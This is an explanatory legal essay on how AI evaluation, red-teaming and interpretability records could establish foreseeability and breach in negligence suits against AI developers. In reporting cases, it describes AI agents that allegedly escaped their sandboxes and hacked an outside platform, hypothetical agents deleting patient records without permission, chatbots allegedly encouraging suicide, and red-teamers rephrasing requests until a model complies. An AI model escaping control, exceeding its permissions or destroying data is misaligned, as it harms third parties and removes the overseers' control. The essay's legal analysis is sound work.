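# Whether AI evaluations and interpretability findings could prove foreseeability and breach in a negligence case

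## How a negligence claim works and what AI developers record

Negligence is the part of tort law (the law of private wrongs) that makes people pay for injuries they cause through carelessness. US judges have developed most of it case by case, and it differs somewhat from state to state. It covers almost any activity that puts others at risk, including training and releasing an AI model. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers (the companies that train and release models) under existing law.

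Suppose that before releasing a model, a developer's staff find that it can help someone break into a hospital's computers, and one of them writes a report. The company releases the model anyway. A criminal uses it to disable a hospital's network, and a patient dies because treatment is unavailable. The family sues, and their lawyers find the report. They could try to use it to prove that the harm was foreseeable and that the company breached its duty of care by releasing the model.

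Suits against AI developers are now common, though most concern a different danger. Many of the suits Ramakrishnan lists allege that a chatbot encouraged a suicide or reinforced a delusion. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted eight suits against the company by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week of October 2026. That same week, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three suits accusing OpenAI of negligence, over harms that include the death of a 15-year-old.

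### What the plaintiff must prove

Lawyers usually break a negligence claim into duty, breach, causation and harm. Duty is a legal obligation to be careful toward people like the plaintiff. Breach is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken against a foreseeable risk. *Figuring Foreseeability* (Owen, 2009) lists five elements because it splits causation in two. The carelessness must in fact have affected whether the injury happened, and the link between them must be close enough to justify liability, which courts call proximate cause. Harm usually means bodily injury or damage to property. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a sales model that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. The developer would escape a negligence claim under current law, since courts recognise a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances.

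The plaintiff must prove the claim by a "preponderance of the evidence", which *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) describes as a likelihood of more than 50%. If jurors think the two sides' accounts are equally likely, they must decide for the developer.

The judge decides whether a duty exists, and the jury decides what the defendant did and whether it fell short of reasonable care. California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (Judicial Council of California, 2024), therefore omits duty and lists three things the plaintiff must prove: that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (Zipursky, 2009), a critique of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, explains that a judge may decide breach instead of the jury only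 when reasonable people could not disagree about it. The Restatement is a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and professors, and courts often follow it but are not required to.

An injured person may also be able to sue for product liability, on the theory that the model was defective. The jury then looks more at the product than at the developer's conduct, and in some versions the plaintiff need not show carelessness at all. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes product liability as a mix of stricter and more negligence-like standards that varies by state. Whether software counts as a product is also unsettled. Even if it does, Ramakrishnan argues, product liability will miss many injuries that occur without a commercial sale, such as those caused by a stolen model or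 one that a company uses only internally. Negligence has a wider reach, and a negligence case centres on what the developer knew and what it did about it.

### Where foreseeability enters

Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated harm of that general kind. Courts consider foreseeability when deciding duty, breach and proximate cause, with different consequences for each.

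At the duty stage, a judge can use foreseeability to end a case early. OpenAI is seeking this outcome in a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, in which the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it had no way of knowing about the planned attack and no obligation to warn anyone. If a judge accepts this kind of argument, no jury will see the developer's test files. The Restatement's drafters disapprove of using foreseeability this way. Under their approach, as Steenson (2023) summarises it, foreseeability plays no part in deciding duty and is instead a factor in breach, which the jury decides. Owen objects that foreseeability belongs at the start of the negligence analysis, where it can screen out claims. Because states differ, the same test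 report could reach a jury in one state and be irrelevant to an early dismissal in another.

Under the Restatement, whether a defendant breached its duty depends mainly on the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions that would have reduced the risk. A test report can bear directly on likelihood and severity, but it may contain nothing about the burden of precautions, which must be weighed against them.

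Under the Restatement, proximate cause limits a careless person's liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. Zipursky retells the stock example of a father who hands his child a loaded gun, which the child drops on someone's foot. Giving the child the gun was negligent because the child might fire it, so the father is not liable for the bruised foot. Similarly, a developer's report on hacking risks would not help someone poisoned by following a wrong drug dose from the same model. How broadly to describe the risk is disputed, and many cases depend on it.

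Misuse complicates proximate cause further, because a criminal's act comes between the developer's conduct and the victim's injury. Courts tend to treat that act as breaking the chain of causation if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Van der Merwe and colleagues think AI developers will often struggle to argue that misuse was unforeseeable, because many experts warn of serious misuse and many of the companies acknowledge the possibility themselves. They add that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and might do the same for AI developers. Choi is more dismissive of the defence that a model's own behaviour was too unpredictable to foresee, arguing that the precise manner of injury matters little if its general nature was foreseeable.

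### What the developer knew, and when

Courts judge foreseeability as of the moment the defendant acted. Owen quotes the first Restatement, under which the reasonable person has whatever information the actor "knows or should know" at that time. A danger discovered later does not make the earlier decision careless, even if the danger seems obvious in hindsight.

The date of a test therefore affects what it can help prove. If the hospital test finished in March and the company released the model in April, the report helps show that the release was careless. If the test finished in June, it cannot show that the company knew of the danger in April, though the family could argue that a reasonable company would have run the test before then. The June test may also support a claim that the company was careless to leave the model unchanged in July, since Choi includes deployment and maintenance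 in the conduct that a jury would examine.

That last argument rests on constructive knowledge, meaning what the law treats a defendant as knowing because reasonable inquiry would have revealed it. Actual knowledge, also called notice, is information the defendant had. Either can support a finding of negligence. An early example of the principle is *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837, in which a man built a hayrick near his neighbour's cottages and it caught fire. The court held that following his own best judgment did not excuse him. According to the Restatement, reasonable care sometimes requires a person to find out how likely an injury is. For AI, Choi would treat every developer as knowing commonly used techniques, but would not expect anyone to have adopted cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice.

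Since constructive knowledge can be enough, a plaintiff does not strictly need a memo showing that the company knew of the danger. Lawyers look for one anyway, partly because it is easier to prove what a company knew than what it should have known, and partly because it can help them win punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation. California Civil Code section 3294 allows punitive damages where the plaintiff proves "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than preponderance. Malice includes a conscious disregard for the safety of others, which requires that the defendant knew of the danger.

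To win punitive damages, a plaintiff must prove more than knowledge. If the defendant did not intend to injure, the conduct must also have been "despicable", according to the case law collected in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages*. In a ruling on a punitive damages claim against a corporation, the Santa Barbara Superior Court noted that the state of mind must belong to an officer, director or managing agent. A report that reached no one above a junior engineer might therefore help prove negligence without supporting punitive damages.

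A recent social media trial gives some idea of how internal documents affect a jury. In March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, and found that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming a woman who had used them since childhood. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that her lawyers had shown jurors internal documents about Meta's efforts to attract and keep children and teenagers. The award was $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. The punitive phase followed from a finding of malice, according to Huamani and Ortutay's *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case* (2026). A judge has refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and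 both companies are appealing, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). The jury heard weeks of other testimony, so it is hard to say how much the documents contributed. Jurors can also understand the business aims and user behaviour recorded in those documents without help, while an AI test score is harder to interpret.

### The records

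A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as carry out a cyberattack. Testers give the model a set of tasks, often with extra tools and its safeguards off, and score how many it completes. The tests usually measure capability (what the model can do when pushed) rather than propensity (what it tends to do in ordinary use). The developer's staff run many of these tests during training and in the weeks before release, and outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute run others. The tests produce scores, transcripts and often an internal memo comparing the results with the company's safety framework, its published policy on which test results trigger which precautions. A shorter account usually appears in the system card, the developer's report on the model's test results and safeguards at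 release.

Red-teaming is a search for inputs or situations that make a model behave harmfully. It is less structured than an evaluation. A red-teamer might pose as a distressed teenager, or rephrase a forbidden request twenty ways until the model complies. Companies do this before release and often continue afterwards, using employees, hired specialists and sometimes members of the public who earn a reward for each flaw they report. The work leaves an untidy record of transcripts, emails, bug tracker entries and perhaps an outside firm's final report. In a lawsuit, the tracker entry may be more useful than the transcript because it can show who received the warning and what they did about it.

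Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations, not just its outputs. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. Researchers can record those numbers while the model answers honestly and while it answers deceptively, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. They can also alter the numbers to see whether the model's behaviour changes. This work requires access to the model's internals, so a company's own researchers do most of it on proprietary models, while academics can study models whose internals are public. Some developers include interpretability findings in their assessments before release. Other findings are published months later in research papers, with code and saved data, and a plaintiff relying on a late paper would again have to show what the developer knew or should have known when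 it released the model.

Developers also keep logs of what their models do in operation, and in some cases these will matter more than any test. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined researchers prompting a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought with three other organisations, describes a similar escape. It alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their protected environments at OpenAI and hacked an outside platform, and that the company discovered this only days later. The claim is not for negligence, but in a negligence case the logs would be the natural place to find out when the agents escaped and whether anyone should have noticed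 sooner.

### Admissibility and sufficiency

The judge decides whether a record is admissible, meaning whether the jury may see it. A developer might object that the record has little to do with the injury, or that it is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true. The developer might also challenge the expert who would explain the record, in federal court under Rule 702 and the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision on unreliable expert testimony.

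Sufficiency is whether the evidence is enough to win. The plaintiff first has to meet the burden of production, which means offering enough evidence on each element for a reasonable jury to find in the plaintiff's favour, and then persuade the actual jury.

The family could lose even if the judge admits the hospital report over every objection. The report shows that the developer knew the model could help with such an attack, but it is weak evidence of breach if the company added safeguards after the test and checked that they worked. Causation fails if the attacker could have done the same damage without the model. Conversely, a judge can exclude a study that most engineers would find convincing.

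Ramakrishnan expects that when a model behaves egregiously, the plaintiff will probably find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury. As initial support he cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit against a chatbot company in which a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss the claims in 2025. That support is thin, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss considers what the plaintiff alleges, not what the plaintiff can prove. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury weighed the company's files. Most viable tort claims settle, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, so for many plaintiffs the practical value of a damaging report will be a larger settlement offer from the developer.

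## How specific the foreseen harm must be

The more specifically an injury is described, the less foreseeable it looks. Suppose a clinic tells an AI agent to free up space on its server. The agent deletes the patients' allergy records, and a patient dies after a nurse gives her a drug she was allergic to. Her family would say the danger was that an agent might destroy data without permission. The developer would describe it as this agent misreading this instruction and deleting this folder on a day when the backup had failed. Both descriptions are accurate. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026), Cecil Abungu, a doctoral researcher at Cambridge, expects plaintiffs in lawsuits over AI agents to describe the risk in general terms, while defendants call the particular chain of events too remote or novel.

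How the harm is described affects which of the developer's records matter. A test in which the agent deleted files it had no permission to touch is strong evidence under the family's description, but hardly any test could match the developer's description.

### The kind of harm and the manner

Courts generally require the defendant to have been able to foresee the kind of harm that occurred, but don't require foresight of exactly how it came about.

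A well-known example is *United Novelty v. Daniels*, a Mississippi case from 1949. A 19-year-old employee was cleaning coin-operated machines with gasoline in a small room where a gas heater burned with an open flame. A rat ran out of one machine with gasoline on its fur, caught fire under the heater and fled back inside. The machine exploded and killed the employee. The state's Supreme Court upheld a judgment against the company. Anyone could have foreseen that gasoline near an open flame might ignite, even though nobody could have foreseen the rat. In the clinic's case, the failed backup and the misread instruction correspond to the rat.

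The rule also protects defendants. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's charterers could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that the charterers did not have to pay for the fire damage. They could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf, but fire was a different kind of damage.

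Five years later the Privy Council considered the same fire in a suit by the owners of ships that had burned at the wharf. On different evidence, the trial judge found that officers of the ship that caused the spill would have regarded fire as possible, though very unlikely. The Privy Council held the charterers liable because a reasonable person would not ignore even a small risk of fire when stopping the spill would have cost nothing. American courts do not have to follow either decision, but the two cases show that liability can depend heavily on evidence of what a competent engineer would have known. An AI test report could supply that kind of evidence.

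The rule is less clear in practice. Connecticut's courts, for example, ask whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk", so the parties can dispute how similar the injury and the risk must be. Abungu also lists an unexpected chain of events among the reasons a plaintiff can lose on proximate cause, which seems to contradict the idea that the manner of harm does not matter. But the plaintiff won in the case Abungu cites on this point. A collision sent a railway engine around a circular track until it struck a passenger in a second crash, and the court still held the injury foreseeable.

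When jurors consider breach, they have even less reason to focus on the exact injury. In an example Abungu borrows from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers. By the same reasoning, a test that reveals some of the dangers a model creates can help prove breach even if another of those dangers caused the plaintiff's injury.

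At least some states also require that the defendant should have foreseen harm to someone in the victim's position. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, a New York case from 1928, a railroad guard caused a passenger's package to fall. Fireworks inside it exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the railroad owed her no duty because she was outside the foreseeable zone of danger. William Andrews, dissenting, would have recognised a duty to people in general and let the jury decide whether her injury was too remote.

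An AI developer could use Cardozo's reasoning in its defense when an agent harms a stranger. Suppose tests showed only that the agent damaged its own user's files, but it then attacked another company's servers. That company would have to explain why the danger to it was also foreseeable. Such an explanation became easier in July 2026, when an OpenAI system hacked another AI company on its own, as ABC News reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

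### The argument from design choices

Judges are most likely to insist on a narrow description of the harm at the duty stage, before a jury hears the case. In a 2011 study, Cardi reviewed the case law of every US jurisdiction. Most courts looked at the particular plaintiff's injury or risk when deciding whether a duty existed. Others asked whether the injury belonged to a class of risk that the defendant had created, though they often ended up looking closely at the facts too. Only a handful consistently asked whether the defendant's conduct had created some general range of harm. Abungu relies on Cardi's study and finds that little has changed since.

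Abungu would relax the requirement only when an autonomous agent causes personal injury and the victim sues the developer. Autonomous agents here are systems that can plan and carry out a series of steps with little or no supervision, so an ordinary chatbot would probably not qualify.

The argument begins with how engineers define a component. They specify its inputs, outputs and the relation between them, and leave everything else out. In an example Abungu takes from Andrew Selbst and colleagues, the designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and does not consider where the beans come from. AI developers similarly pick architectures with billions of interacting parameters because these perform well, and let training find whatever internal rules give accurate results. In reinforcement learning, they specify a reward and let the model learn how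 to earn it. Nobody writes the resulting rules, so even the developer struggles to read them or predict what the model will do.

Abungu concludes that the opacity and unpredictability of AI systems result from the developer's decisions and are not inherent in AI. It would be unfair to let a developer escape liability by pointing to unpredictability that it created. The case for helping the plaintiff is strongest when the harm is a personal injury, because tort law has long protected people's bodies more than their finances.

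Abungu's proposal would affect states differently. Oregon's courts in effect presume foreseeability when deciding duty, and Abungu would not change that. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but can set it aside for policy reasons. Abungu would let them do so only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a serious threat to national security. The largest change would be in New York, where courts examine the facts of each case. They would instead treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it resulted from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) of an AI agent.

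Abungu applies this to a hospital whose scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, causing the patient's death. In New York today, the developer could argue that nobody would have anticipated this particular error, and might win before trial. Under the proposal, the family would get past the duty stage without showing that the error was predictable. Abungu would leave breach and proximate cause unchanged, so the developer could still argue to the jury that it tested the agent carefully or that this injury was not a foreseeable result. A plaintiff would therefore have less need of test records to reach trial, but would still need them just as much to win.

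The reasoning about design choices is open to question. Abungu compares opaque AI to cases where courts shifted the burden of proof because the defendant's own conduct left the plaintiff without evidence. In one of them, *Summers v. Tice* (California, 1948), two hunters fired toward a third man, who could not prove whose shot had hit him. The court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his. But the court already knew that both had been careless, and the missing evidence concerned only causation. When a model is opaque, it may be unclear whether the developer was careless.

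There may also be no transparent model that does the job as well. Abungu suggests decision trees, rule-based systems and shallow neural networks, but accepts that developers often reject them as less accurate or harder to scale. That understates the gap, since nobody knows how to build a decision tree that can debug software or hold a conversation. If the only transparent option is to have no product, a jury weighing the burden of precautions could easily find the opaque model a reasonable choice. Abungu is right that an entire industry's custom can fall short of reasonable care, but a plaintiff who attacks the custom still has to identify something the industry should have done instead.

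The remaining argument is that fairness requires a company that profits from a powerful but unpredictable method to pay when the method injures someone. Abungu seems to accept something like this, because the proposal would not require victims to trace their injury to any particular design choice. The argument is close to the usual one for strict liability, which makes a defendant pay without proof of carelessness. Abungu acknowledges that many of the reasons for strict liability apply here.

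The argument works better for autonomy than for opacity, because a developer can limit what a model may do without changing the model. Requiring an agent to ask before deleting anything does not make it easier to understand, but it does make it much less likely to destroy a clinic's records.

Other scholars favour a broad description of the risk without relying on design choices. In Abungu's summary, Gabriel Weil would hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm, and he applies this to proximate cause. Maarten Herbosch thinks that negligence law needs only targeted refinements and that liability is possible whenever a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. Both views are close to applying the ordinary rule about kind and manner to a new technology, which is probably easier to ask of a judge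 than a special rule for AI agents. Van der Merwe and colleagues are more cautious and think it unclear how courts will decide which injuries from AI are unforeseeable. Their caution seems justified, given how much states differ on duty.

### The defence that AI is unpredictable

A developer might argue that nobody, including its own engineers, could have predicted what its model did. Yavar Bathaee set out a version of this argument in 2018, asking how a reasonable person could foresee a system's behaviour if the people who built it cannot. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland add that developers in this position cannot know which tests or safeguards would be enough.

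The defence that a developer could not predict an agent's specific action is weaker than it appears. A developer may have no idea which file an agent will delete next and still know that it sometimes deletes files it should leave alone. Knowing that the agent behaves erratically is itself a reason to restrict its access. The defence is more convincing when the whole kind of behaviour is new. If no model had done such a thing before, in a test or in use, the developer could fairly say that it had no reason to expect it. The plaintiff might reply that more testing would have revealed the danger, but that is an argument about failure to investigate.

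California has ruled out one form of the defence. Civil Code section 1714.46 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* reproduces the definition of AI, which covers systems with varying levels of autonomy, so the ban should extend to chatbots as well as agents.

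The section leaves foreseeability open. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant may still present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", along with evidence that someone else was partly at fault. This appears deliberate, since a California Legislature analysis notes that Senate amendments of September 2, 2025 clarified the bill's effect on certain defences and evidence.

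The developer of the clinic's agent could therefore argue that no reasonable developer would have expected an agent to delete records, but not that the agent, rather than the company, deleted them. These arguments may sound similar in court, and judges will have to decide when testimony about a model's unpredictability amounts to the forbidden one. The wording adds some confusion, because the defendant normally has to prove an affirmative defence, whereas the plaintiff has to prove foreseeability in a negligence case. Since nothing in the section shifts that burden, the plaintiff presumably still must prove foreseeability.

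Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition narrow and says that some AI developers have tried to make the forbidden argument. The defendants in the best-known chatbot case made a different argument against the negligence claim.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. The defendants argued that they owed him no duty because they had no special relationship with him. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted part of this argument when it ruled on their motions to dismiss. In Florida, someone who would not otherwise have a duty to prevent a suicide can acquire one by taking custody and control of the person, as a hospital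 does. Garcia conceded that the defendants had no physical custody or control of her son.

The judge found a duty on a broader basis. Florida law recognises one whenever an activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and the defendant can control the risk. Garcia had made many allegations that the defendants knew of the dangers, including that Google refused in 2021 to release an earlier chatbot model, LaMDA, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that Google employees worried that users would "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's words. The judge did not require allegations closer to predicting a suicide, and held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public.

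The alleged internal warnings also helped Garcia's separate claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. That claim requires actual knowledge, so proving that Google should have known would not be enough. The judge held that Google's internal reports about LaMDA's dangers, if they were as Garcia described, could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

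The ruling is less of a threat to developers in other states because Florida's test for duty is general, while a judge in New York might have asked whether this boy's death was foreseeable on the facts. The parties also settled, so no jury decided whether a warning that users would read too much into a chatbot's words made a suicide foreseeable for the purposes of breach or proximate cause.

### Public warnings by executives

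Leaders of AI companies have often said in public that their technology could be disastrous. On November 12, 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Their complaint collects many of these statements.

This is an unfair-competition suit, not a negligence suit, so the plaintiffs do not have to prove that anyone was careless toward a particular injured person. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. According to ABC News, they say they were injured by having to divert resources from other work to deal with threats from AI. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists five practices they object to, including deploying systems that hack other people's computers and systems that can escape their developers' control. The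 plaintiffs also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. As of November 13, the day after the filing, no defendant had responded in court and no judge had ruled.

The statements could reappear in negligence cases, where some would be more useful than others. Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, as saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as estimating about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Neither remark would help the patient's family much in the clinic case. Both concern harm on a different scale from hers, caused by systems that mostly did not exist yet, and neither identifies a precaution that would have saved her, other than not building AI at all.

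Some of the other material is more specific. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has written about risks from misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so a victim of a cyberattack carried out with a Meta model could quote him to show that the company had considered that danger. Anthropic warned in an amended filing for its stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. The warning concerns how severe the harm could be, not how likely it is. Anthropic could also say that companies list risks in such filings to warn investors and tend to list everything.

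General warnings may be most useful for rebutting a defence that the harm was unpredictable. An executive who has said in public that AI systems might escape human control will have trouble persuading a jury that nobody at the company had imagined an agent acting without permission. The nonprofits make a related allegation, that the companies know their systems do not consistently act as intended. But a general warning shows only that the company had thought about a broad category of danger, not that this model, when released, was likely to cause this kind of injury.

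### From a general warning to a matching test

In the clinic case, a record is more valuable as evidence the more closely it describes the injury that occurred. The family might find any of the following records from before the release.

| What existed before release | What it would support |
|---|---|
| An executive's public statement that AI could escape human control | A duty of care, in a state that asks only about general risk. It adds little on breach. |
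| Published research in which several companies' agents deleted files without permission | Constructive knowledge of this kind of harm, and an argument that a reasonable developer would have tested for it. |
| A customer's complaint that the developer's previous model had deleted records | Notice, if the family can show that the new model is similar enough to the old one. |
| A test in which this model deleted files it had no permission to touch | Foreseeability for both breach and proximate cause, under the rule about kind and manner. |
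| A test in which this model, when told to free up space, deleted medical records | The same, with very little room left for a narrower description. It could also help prove the knowledge needed for punitive damages, if the report reached senior management. |

The family does not need a test that predicted how the loss would happen. A test showing that the model deleted files without permission should be specific enough, because the clinic's loss was of that kind. A test showing that the model could write malware would help them much less, however alarming the result, because it reveals a different danger.

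Specific tests can also help the developer. If its staff had repeatedly told the model to free up space on a simulated clinic server and the model had never touched a patient's records, those results would be the developer's best evidence that the harm was not foreseeable.

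## What dangerous-capability evaluations can prove

How much a test result proves depends on how the testers produced it. ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI runs on its models before release, is a useful example because the company has described it in some detail. It was also under way in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

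### How testers produce a result

An evaluation starts with tasks that represent the danger. In an ExploitGym task, the model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), ExploitGym has 898 tasks, some of which may have no known solution.

The testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. They add tools and switch off safeguards, and they might also give the model a long time to reason and several attempts. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it ran ExploitGym without the filters meant to stop its public models from hacking, because it wanted to estimate the most a model could do.

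Scoring is simple when a program can check whether the model found the flag, the hidden text it has to retrieve in a hacking exercise. It is harder when a person has to judge whether an attack plan would work, and two graders may disagree.

Next, the developer compares the score with a threshold in its safety framework, which can take considerable judgment. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could work on their own over long periods, and that "proxy evaluations" and its own experts had found no such ability. But Fortune (2026) reported that the company had also said it had no definitive way to measure that ability. In a lawsuit, the discussion behind such a decision could be more useful as evidence than the score, because it might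 show how far the staff trusted their own test.

The public may see only a sentence or a chart about an evaluation in the system card. That summary can leave out the number of attempts, the tools used, the failed runs and the disagreements among staff, so a plaintiff's lawyer will want the full file.

### From a result to an injury

When a model completes a dangerous task in an evaluation, the result is strong evidence only that the model can do the task. The plaintiff still has to persuade the jury that the model would do something similar in actual use, that somebody would get hurt, and that the developer knew or should have known this at release.

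Whether a model that can cause harm would do so in use depends partly on who intends the harm. If a criminal uses a model to disable a hospital's network, an injured patient's family needs evidence that a determined user could get past the model's safeguards, which a test with the safeguards off cannot provide. The family does not have to show that the model is inclined to attack hospitals, because the criminal supplied the intention.

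The case of the clinic's lost allergy records is different because nobody asked the agent to delete them. Any agent with access to files can delete them, so testing that capability would prove almost nothing. This family needs evidence of propensity, meaning how often the agent deletes things without permission during ordinary work.

Whether somebody would get hurt depends on factors outside the model, such as whether a clinic keeps backups or a hospital's security team would notice an intruder. It also depends on what an attacker could have done without the model. Testers can get some evidence of this by comparing people who have the model's help with people who don't, but a score on a set of hacking tasks provides little.

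To prove what the developer knew, a plaintiff has to rely on the dates on the evaluation file and the names of the people who received it. A high score that nobody read is weaker evidence of notice than a modest score that the head of safety discussed in a meeting.

### A hypothetical test of 3,000 tasks

Suppose the developer of the clinic's agent tests it on 3,000 simulated office tasks before release, and it deletes data without permission in three of them, or 0.1%. If customers then gave the agent a million tasks a day, the same rate would mean about 1,000 unauthorised deletions daily.

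A forecast based on three events is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%, or about 200 to 2,900 deletions a day. Many of these would be harmless, since agents mostly handle files that someone can restore. If one deletion in a thousand destroyed something that a patient's safety depended on, the middle forecast would be one such loss a day. A developer who had seen the three deletions would struggle to argue that such a loss was unforeseeable.

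The forecast is reliable only if the test conditions match actual use, which the developer's expert would dispute. All three deletions might have come from one odd scenario that customers rarely encounter, or the product might include instructions and checks that the test left out. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computer infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. A 100-fold reduction would cut the hypothetical forecast from 1,000 deletions a day to 10. The plaintiff's expert could answer that real customers also do things the testers never thought of.

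Now suppose the agent had deleted nothing in the 3,000 tasks. If its true rate of unauthorised deletion is *p* and the tasks are independent, the chance of a clean test is (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 0.1%, so the clean test is still compatible with nearly 1,000 deletions a day. If the true rate were one in 10,000, or 100 deletions a day, a test of this size would find no deletions about 74% of the time. To lower the upper bound to one deletion a day, the developer would need about three million tasks with no deletions.

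A clean test of 3,000 tasks therefore does not establish whether the harm was foreseeable. The upper bound is the highest rate of deletions reasonably consistent with the data, and a jury cannot find that deletions were likely merely because the test was too small to rule them out. The family would need other evidence, such as complaints about an earlier model. The clean test would still help the developer show that it had looked for the problem, especially if it had chosen the number of tasks based on how many customers it expected.

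### A test of a simulated company network

A dozen trials can be enough to establish a capability, far fewer than the thousands needed to measure rare accidents. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 1, 2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The builders planted no deliberate route in, because the institute wanted to know whether a model could find its own way through a network whose design had passed a security review. The institute tested three OpenAI models on it with their cyber safeguards disabled.

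GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network in all 12 of its attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

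Twelve successes in 12 attempts are very good evidence of capability, since they imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on this network. The low cost also bears on how likely an attack is, because far more people can afford a $50 attack than one that takes a team of experts.

The result is weaker evidence about an attack on a real hospital. Thesis9 points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The AI Security Institute warns that the results do not reflect the model's performance with safeguards on, as they are in the public version. A family suing over a real attack would have to show how the criminal got around those safeguards, or that they were too weak.

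OpenAI had independently rated both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. In a blog post accompanying the report, the institute said its findings supported that rating. The rating is more useful than the institute's test for proving that OpenAI knew of the danger, because it is the company's own conclusion about its models.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and the institute's report appeared on December 1. Suppose a criminal used the model against a hospital in mid-November. The family could use the report to show that the model was capable of such an attack, but its publication came too late to have warned OpenAI. To show that OpenAI had earlier warning, they would look to the date of the "Critical" rating, any results the institute shared privately before release, and a public statement from August 26 in which OpenAI wrote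 that its Astra-class models "may have cyber-critical capabilities". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company was delaying Astra's release at the time while it re-evaluated its safety practices.

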